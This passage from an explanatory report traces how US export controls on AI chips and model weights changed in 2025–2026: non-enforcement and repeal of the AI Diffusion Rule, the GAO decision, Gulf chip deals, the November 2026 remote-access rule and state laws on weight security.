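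Commerce published two versions of the press release. In a PDF dated 12 May, it said it had "initiated" a rescission, and on a web page dated 13 May, it said it had "announced" one. A company could take an announced rescission to be complete, but Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process. Law firms' headlines also varied, with Akin publishing *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) and Reed Smith publishing *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

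BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day:

- **Chinese chips.** BIS warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models. The warning relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies to buy, use or service an item covered by US export controls if they know that someone has broken those controls in supplying it.
- **Training Chinese models.** BIS warned of the consequences of letting Chinese companies train or run AI models on American chips. According to Reed Smith, it emphasised the "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence because of what a buyer plans to do with an item, even if the item would not otherwise need one.
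- **Diversion.** BIS advised American companies on how to keep smugglers out of their supply chains.

All three documents explained existing law and set no new limit on the number of chips a country could buy. FDD later judged the administration's guidance on diversion less effective because it lacked binding restrictions.

### Why the rule stayed on the books

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules, repealing a regulation counts as rulemaking, so the agency has to issue another regulation to do it. Until then, the old one remains law.

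Agencies have broad freedom to choose which violations to pursue, because they can't investigate every case and courts rarely review a decision not to act. Kessler could therefore stop enforcement immediately, but the licence requirements stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

BIS could have repealed the rule much sooner. The Export Control Reform Act let it skip the usual comment period, and the eventual repeal took effect the day it was published. BIS may have wanted to publish the repeal and a replacement together, but the administration withdrew a draft replacement in March 2026.

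Suppose an American company had an order for 5,000 H100s from a Polish cloud company in the summer of 2025. The regulation required a licence, but BIS had announced that it would not enforce that requirement. The main risk in shipping without a licence was that a later administration might enforce it, since the government generally has five years to bring a case over an export violation. That risk was probably small, because the exporter could reply that it had relied on BIS's public promise.

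BIS also did not explain in the press release whether companies could still use the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, such as an order for 100 H100s from a university in Dubai. Before 2025, exporters had needed a licence for such a sale.

eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online text of section 742.6, shows that in June 2026 developers of large closed models still needed a licence to send weights under ECCN 4E091 to any destination. Kessler's order covered this requirement because it was part of the rule. The chip requirements had replaced older ones, but no earlier control had been designed for weights. So if BIS kept its promise, a developer could send covered weights to a partner in Singapore, or even to a company in China, without a licence under ECCN 4E091. Other export controls, such as those on military users and blacklisted companies, could still have applied.

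### The Government Accountability Office's decision

On 19 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the rescission announced in the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to send every new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject the rule through special procedures.

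The Act uses a broad definition of "rule" taken from the Administrative Procedure Act. It covers agency statements that apply to future conduct and set out law, policy or the agency's own procedures. Commerce argued in January 2026 that the press release did not qualify, for three reasons:

1. The press release was only the first step towards repealing the rule. Commerce cited a federal appeals court's test, under which an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences.
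2. The order to staff merely told the public how Commerce would use its discretion over enforcement.
3. GAO had exempted similar changes before. One was a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally, and another was the end of a programme that sent some migrants back to Mexico to await their hearings.

GAO issued decision B-337935 on 12 May 2026, a year after the date on the PDF. It considered the planned repeal separately from the order not to enforce the rule. GAO agreed with Commerce about the repeal, finding no final action to review because the department had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule.

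GAO disagreed with Commerce about the order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It reasoned that the appeals court's test determines when someone can challenge an agency in court, not how Congress oversees agencies under the Congressional Review Act. GAO also saw nothing provisional about the order, because Commerce had not called it a draft or asked for comments, and the order applied to every company that the rule covered.

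Commerce's third argument was the hardest to answer. It relied on the Act's exemption for rules about an agency's own procedures that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. In 2024, GAO had applied this exemption to a one-year Department of Education policy that spared student borrowers the usual penalties for missed payments. The payments were still due and interest kept building up, so GAO concluded that the borrowers' obligations had not changed. Exporters' obligations under the AI Diffusion Rule had not formally changed either.

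GAO distinguished Commerce's action from the Department of Education's. Education had delayed some penalties for a fixed period, while Commerce was acting as if the whole rule no longer existed. GAO thought Commerce's action was closer to a case it had decided in January 2026, in which the credit union regulator had used a press statement to tell some credit unions that they no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees.

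Commerce had also weakened its claim that the order was an internal matter by telling GAO that not enforcing the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. On that view, the policy had never properly taken effect, and companies should have been applying for licences since 15 May 2025. The decision changed little in practice because, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained, GAO can't force BIS to enforce a licence requirement. The firm did think the decision had added to the confusion among exporters.

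Congress did not overturn the policy. That would have required both houses to pass a resolution of disapproval, and either President Trump to sign it or Congress to override his veto. The resolution would have cancelled only the general policy, so BIS could still have decided case by case not to pursue violations.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The confusion mattered most for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. Since 17 November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in one, wherever the buyer was located. For example, selling H100s to a Chinese cloud company for a data centre in Singapore required a licence.

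The regulations divide advanced chips into two classes, named after paragraphs in the control list. The ".a" class contains the most powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips, and the ".b" class contains somewhat weaker ones. The 2023 control on Chinese subsidiaries, in section 744.23, covered both classes. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licence requirement for ".a" chips in section 742.6. This made the separate requirement for Chinese subsidiaries redundant for those chips, so BIS removed ".a" chips from section 744.23.

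The text of the two sections confirms this. In the version of section 744.23 on BIS's website, the paragraph on buyers with Chinese parents lists ".b" chips and high-bandwidth memory but not ".a" chips. Section 742.6, as eCFR reproduces it, requires a licence to send ".a" chips to "any destination worldwide" and does not mention where the buyer or its parent is based.

For a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, the effects were:

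| Chip class | Control from November 2023 | Control from January 2025 | If BIS stopped enforcing the whole worldwide requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ".a" (strongest) | Licence needed because of the parent | Licence needed, as for all buyers | No licence requirement enforced |
| ".b" (somewhat weaker) | Licence needed because of the parent | Licence needed because of the parent | Licence needed because of the parent |

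If the May 2025 announcement suspended the entire worldwide requirement, an exporter would have needed a licence to sell the subsidiary a weaker chip but not to sell it the best one.

On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that the administration had in effect left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced AI chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). BIS responded two days later, on a Sunday, with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which stated that exporters still needed a licence to sell ".a" chips to companies with a parent in an arms-embargoed country. BIS said the non-enforcement policy did not apply to this requirement because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule.

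BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published on 17 June, confirmed that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing ".a" chips. It did not settle how to treat a joint venture with both Chinese and other owners. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that lawyers had wondered since 2023 whether a company could have more than one "ultimate parent", and that BIS added to the doubt by using the plural in one sentence of its guidance.

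BIS maintained that it had enforced the control on Chinese subsidiaries continuously since November 2023. The press release gives this some support, because Commerce complained in it about "new requirements", and the control on subsidiaries was not new. Baker McKenzie calls the result a "snapback", in which suspending the AI Diffusion Rule brought back the control the rule had replaced.

BIS could also argue from the regulation itself. The worldwide licence requirement had incorporated the older requirement for ".a" chips sent directly to China. If BIS had stopped enforcing all of it, exporters could have shipped Blackwell chips directly to China without a licence. Few exporters can have believed this was allowed, especially after January 2026, when the government set terms for selling the H200 to China.

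However, Kessler had told officials not to enforce "the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule", without excluding any part of it. BIS did not publicly explain that exception for more than a year. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reported that exporters had been unsure whether the older control still applied. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump administration officials had spent the first week of June arguing about whether their policy had left a loophole, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

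FDD thought the guidance suggested that such sales had taken place. BIS allowed "bona fide operators of data centers" to go on using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice. Without that allowance, simply running chips bought without a licence might have broken General Prohibition 10. BIS would have had less reason to make the allowance if it believed that every exporter had obtained a licence, though it may only have been a precaution.

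FDD also noted a surge in chip orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are based. The surge is weaker evidence, because the region was building so many data centres that orders would have risen anyway.

The worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations, so selling a Blackwell chip to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia without a licence was a violation throughout. However, BIS had made it unclear what enforcement exporters could reasonably expect. Tech Times dates the problem back nearly 18 months, but only twelve and a half months passed between the announcement and the guidance. The number of chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in that time is unknown.

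Companies that made such sales could still face penalties. In the guidance, BIS directed exporters to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, through which companies report their own violations, usually in the hope of a lighter penalty. BIS could have avoided the dispute by repealing the AI Diffusion Rule promptly and putting ".a" chips back into section 744.23.

### The formal rescission

BIS repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), another interim final rule, intended mainly to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely. BIS normally writes export regulations itself, but it said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this one and directed BIS to issue it.

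BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement for ".a" chips, along with the country caps. It restored the older licence requirements for countries such as China and the Gulf states. It also removed several licence exceptions and ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. The foreign direct product rule for model weights had applied only to models classified under 4E091, so it no longer covered anything.

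Exporters and AI developers saw little immediate change from the repeal, because BIS had never enforced the repealed requirements. But before the repeal, a new Under Secretary could have revived the caps and the control on weights by withdrawing Kessler's order, whereas afterwards the government would need to issue a new regulation.

BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. One was the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception for factories and warehouses. Morrison Foerster does not report why BIS kept it, but without it, the new rule's licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand could have disrupted server production there.

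The other was the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. If BIS had returned to the narrower version, its new licence requirement for Brazil would not have covered many of the Nvidia chips shipped there directly from Taiwan. The Trump administration therefore kept the worldwide jurisdiction over chips, even though it repealed the worldwide licence requirement that had depended on it.

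## What controls chips and model weights now?

The United States still controls exports of advanced chips, but it no longer has an export control specifically for model weights. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to arms-embargoed countries, to the Gulf and Central Asia, and to five more countries where BIS fears diversion. They also need one to send chips to any foreign data centre that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Most countries that the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped, including Poland, India and Switzerland, face no limit. The security of weights depends mainly on state laws and developers' choices.

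### Agreements with the Gulf states

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, in the week Commerce abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus, which G42 would build and run with American companies. According to the White House, the United Arab Emirates promised to prevent diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the country could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

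Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with the United States in November 2025. Commerce then authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

By total processing performance, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s, or 2.7 times one country's allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule. But a national validated end user could have held 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and 270,000 a year later, so these first authorisations were close to what the rule would have allowed a well-secured Gulf company. The five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus could power up to 3.6 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, 11 times the most that one national validated end user could have held in 2027.

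The Gulf states had to negotiate for these chips, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule set public quotas and security terms in advance. The rule also barred an Emirati company from keeping covered American model weights in a data centre that it owned and ran. If the US government wants that protection now, it has to write it into an agreement or an individual chip licence.

### Chip sales to China and a withdrawn draft

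In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but better memory, meets both limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

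Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) sets out what an exporter has to certify:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and the order will not delay American customers or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau are no more than 50% of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for use at home.
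- The Chinese buyer checks its own customers and keeps barred users, such as military bodies, from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested each shipment.

The volume limit is loose. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could have applied to send 500,000 to China, ten times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let Poland buy under ordinary licences in three years. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so the laboratory requirement means they have to enter the United States for testing. There they face a 25% import tariff, which the White House announced the day before the policy took effect. The government would collect its quarter of the revenue through this tariff.

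The policy covers only direct exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS would still presume denial if a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore applied for the same H200s. This prevents Chinese companies from using the new policy to build up computing power abroad, but it also favours installing the chips in China, where American officials would find them hardest to inspect.

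BIS was meanwhile considering a rule that would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The government withdrew the rule from interagency review on 13 March 2026 without giving a reason. An official called it a draft and said any discussions of it had been preliminary. The Trump administration had therefore considered restoring the broadest feature of the Diffusion Rule, which it was refusing to enforce and whose repeal it had announced ten months earlier.

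### The rule of 19 November 2026

The November rule closed a gap that predated the chip controls. BIS had advised companies in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS only partly reversed that advice. Renting itself still does not count as an export, but a supplier now needs a licence for the chips if it knows they will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A company counts as coming from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

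The data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even if the owner or operator bought the chips second-hand and had nothing to do with the original export. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

Twelve million TPP equals the performance of about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But they could have done all the training for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 in just over five months. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's own service, they could generate about 70 billion tokens a day.

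BIS counts data centres together if they share work and copy data as a single system. This makes the threshold hard to evade when training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It is less of an obstacle to running a model, because a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres and send each customer's question to whichever was free.

Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to apply for a licence. Tencent's deal in Japan, for example, is for 15,000 B200s, which together have about 45 times the threshold. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier such arrangements were legal.

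The rule does not require a data-centre licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user. BIS thought these did not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption covers ordinary business at companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, but the same chips can also train language models, so a data centre would have to establish what its customer was using the chips for. Cloud companies would have had the same problem under the AI Diffusion Rule.

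BIS separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final users are. It exempts buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the supplier reports the sales. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The government can add countries to the list, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls.

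For chips going to a data centre in Malaysia, the two requirements work out like this:

| Buyer | Use of the chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Renting 5,000 H100s to Malaysian businesses | No, but the supplier must report |
| French cloud company | Renting 5,000 H100s to Malaysian businesses | Yes, because of the country |
| American cloud company | Renting 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company for a chatbot | Yes, because of the customer |
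| American cloud company | Renting 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company for shopping recommendations | No, but the supplier must report |
| American cloud company | Renting 500 H100s to a Chinese company for a chatbot, with no other such customers | No, but the supplier must report |

The timing was partly due to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused Commerce of acting too late against the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce replied that it had opened an investigation in 2024 and its agents had inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police in 2025. This dispute may help explain why BIS did not write the rule itself.

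Singapore's government said that it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, and that it was asking affected businesses about the likely impact, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

### How the new rule differs from the AI Diffusion Rule

Both rules tried to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres, an aim of the 2025 rule that the law firm Miller & Chevalier also notes. They went about it very differently:

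| | AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Almost every country | Companies from arms-embargoed countries, wherever they rent, and five countries with a high risk of diversion |
| What it counts | Chips sent to each country or held by each company | Computing power that a data centre provides to companies from arms-embargoed countries |
| Training on rented chips | Banned for covered models if the customer came from outside the United States and the listed allies | Licence needed above the threshold, whatever the size of the model |
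| Inference on rented chips | Allowed | Licence needed above the threshold |
| Country caps | 790 million TPP for each capped country | None |
| American cloud companies | At most 7% of their computing power in any one capped country | No percentage limits |
| Model weights | Licence needed for large closed models | No control |

The new rule is stricter about inference, so a Chinese company that wanted to run stolen model weights on thousands of rented chips would now have to get past a check on its ownership.

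For companies with no link to China, the new rule is mostly more lenient. No American rule now reserves frontier training for the United States and its listed allies, so a company in Abu Dhabi or Warsaw may train a model of any size if it can get the chips. The new rule is stricter for small buyers in the five listed countries. Under the 2025 rule, a Malaysian university could have imported up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but now it needs a licence to import even one.

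The November rule also has much less influence than the 2025 rule over how data centres protect models, because its conditions concern who the customers are. BIS mentions "algorithmic theft" among the threats that justify the rule, but only as something hostile states might use advanced AI to commit.

### Does any export control on weights remain?

Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, no category on the Commerce Control List covers model weights as such. An American developer can therefore send the weights of its best closed model to most foreign companies without a licence, probably including ordinary private companies in China.

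Some general controls still apply. The EAR cover almost any unpublished software or technical information in the United States, even if it fits no specific control category. A developer would therefore need a licence to send its weights to Iran, to Huawei or another company on the Entity List (the government's export blacklist), or to anyone it knew would use them to develop weapons of mass destruction. A model built for a weapons system could also fall under the State Department's separate arms export rules.

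These controls depend on who receives the weights and why, not on how capable the model is. They set no security requirements for where developers store the model. They also apply much less to models trained abroad, because the foreign direct product rule for weights no longer applies to anything.

The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests that companies selling chips to China might ask buyers to certify that no barred users have received access to the chips "or any AI models trained with them". This advice is the closest thing to a remaining link between chips and models. BIS does not require such certification, but it could put similar terms about weights into any chip licence it grants, including those for the Gulf.

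### Other protections against theft

Stealing weights is a crime, but few American rules require a developer to make it difficult. The main measures are:

| Measure | Binding? | Does it address theft of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own security frameworks | Voluntary in origin, but California enforces those of large developers | Yes, at a level the company chooses |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, but without a minimum standard |
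| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, through the frameworks that companies must publish |
| Federal pre-release testing | No | Not known, because the terms are secret |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | No | Possibly, depending on standards due in January 2027 |

Leading developers' frameworks generally promise stronger security as models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, for example, recommended levels of protection based on RAND's scale. But a company can also weaken its promises. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety criticised Anthropic for its decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development.

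SB 53 gives these promises legal force. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold BIS used for ECCN 4E091, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a company can comply by describing modest security and providing it, and it can change the framework if it publishes its reasons.

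The law's reporting duty has a larger gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If Chinese spies copied the best model in California and nobody died or was injured as a result, this provision would not require the developer to report the theft.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's, at 72 hours, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

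The European Union imposes a broader duty through its AI Act, which requires developers of models that may pose systemic risks to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty applies to American developers that offer such models in Europe. It resembles BIS's old security terms more than anything in current American law does, though "adequate" is far vaguer than a limit on how fast data can leave a server.

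Federal testing of advanced AI models is voluntary. Trump signed an executive order on 3 June 2026 calling for a way to test them before release, and officials previewed the resulting framework to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies in August. Mitchell reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that the government would not publish the framework. Some attendees complained of getting little guidance on how it would work. Officials exempted open-weight models but were considering whether to include them.

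Testing before release can show the government that a model is dangerous, but testing alone does not protect the model's weights, which a spy could steal during testing. A test result could be a better trigger for strict security than a count of training operations, because it measures what the model can do.

The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the standards cover the storage of model weights, auditors could check security at the American laboratories that the AI Diffusion Rule largely did not regulate.

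### Current proposals

Congress has concentrated on chips. According to Tang, the House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would write into law what BIS has so far done only by regulation, which a later administration could repeal. If it treats remote access itself as the controlled act, it might also cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. The November rule appears to leave them free to do so because it depends on an export, reexport or transfer abroad.

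Senators have proposed bills that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have Commerce track chips after export, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. As Tang describes them, none of these bills would restore the licence requirement for model weights or make access to chips depend on how well a buyer protects its models. The House committee's April 2026 bill addresses distillation, a separate problem.

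Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a broader Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Blocking a release could keep dangerous weights from being published, which ECCN 4E091 was not meant to do. But the draft would also override state AI laws. If those included SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Congress would remove the main American laws that require developers to say how they guard their weights, and the duty of care would have to replace them.

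Legal scholars and practitioners have shifted their discussion to open models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint, but restricting them only works against someone who wants to use a model on a large scale. To keep a model from a small group, the government would have to act before the developer publishes the weights.

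Controlling the publication of model weights would raise a constitutional problem that the AI Diffusion Rule avoided by exempting published weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections anyway. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech, but it later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. American courts have usually expected a system that licenses speech to have short deadlines and prompt access to a judge. Export licensing does not meet these expectations well, because officials can take 90 days to decide an application and the Export Control Reform Act exempts their decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. A new control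 on closed weights could probably reuse much of the 2025 rule's text, but one that covered publication would need a different procedure.
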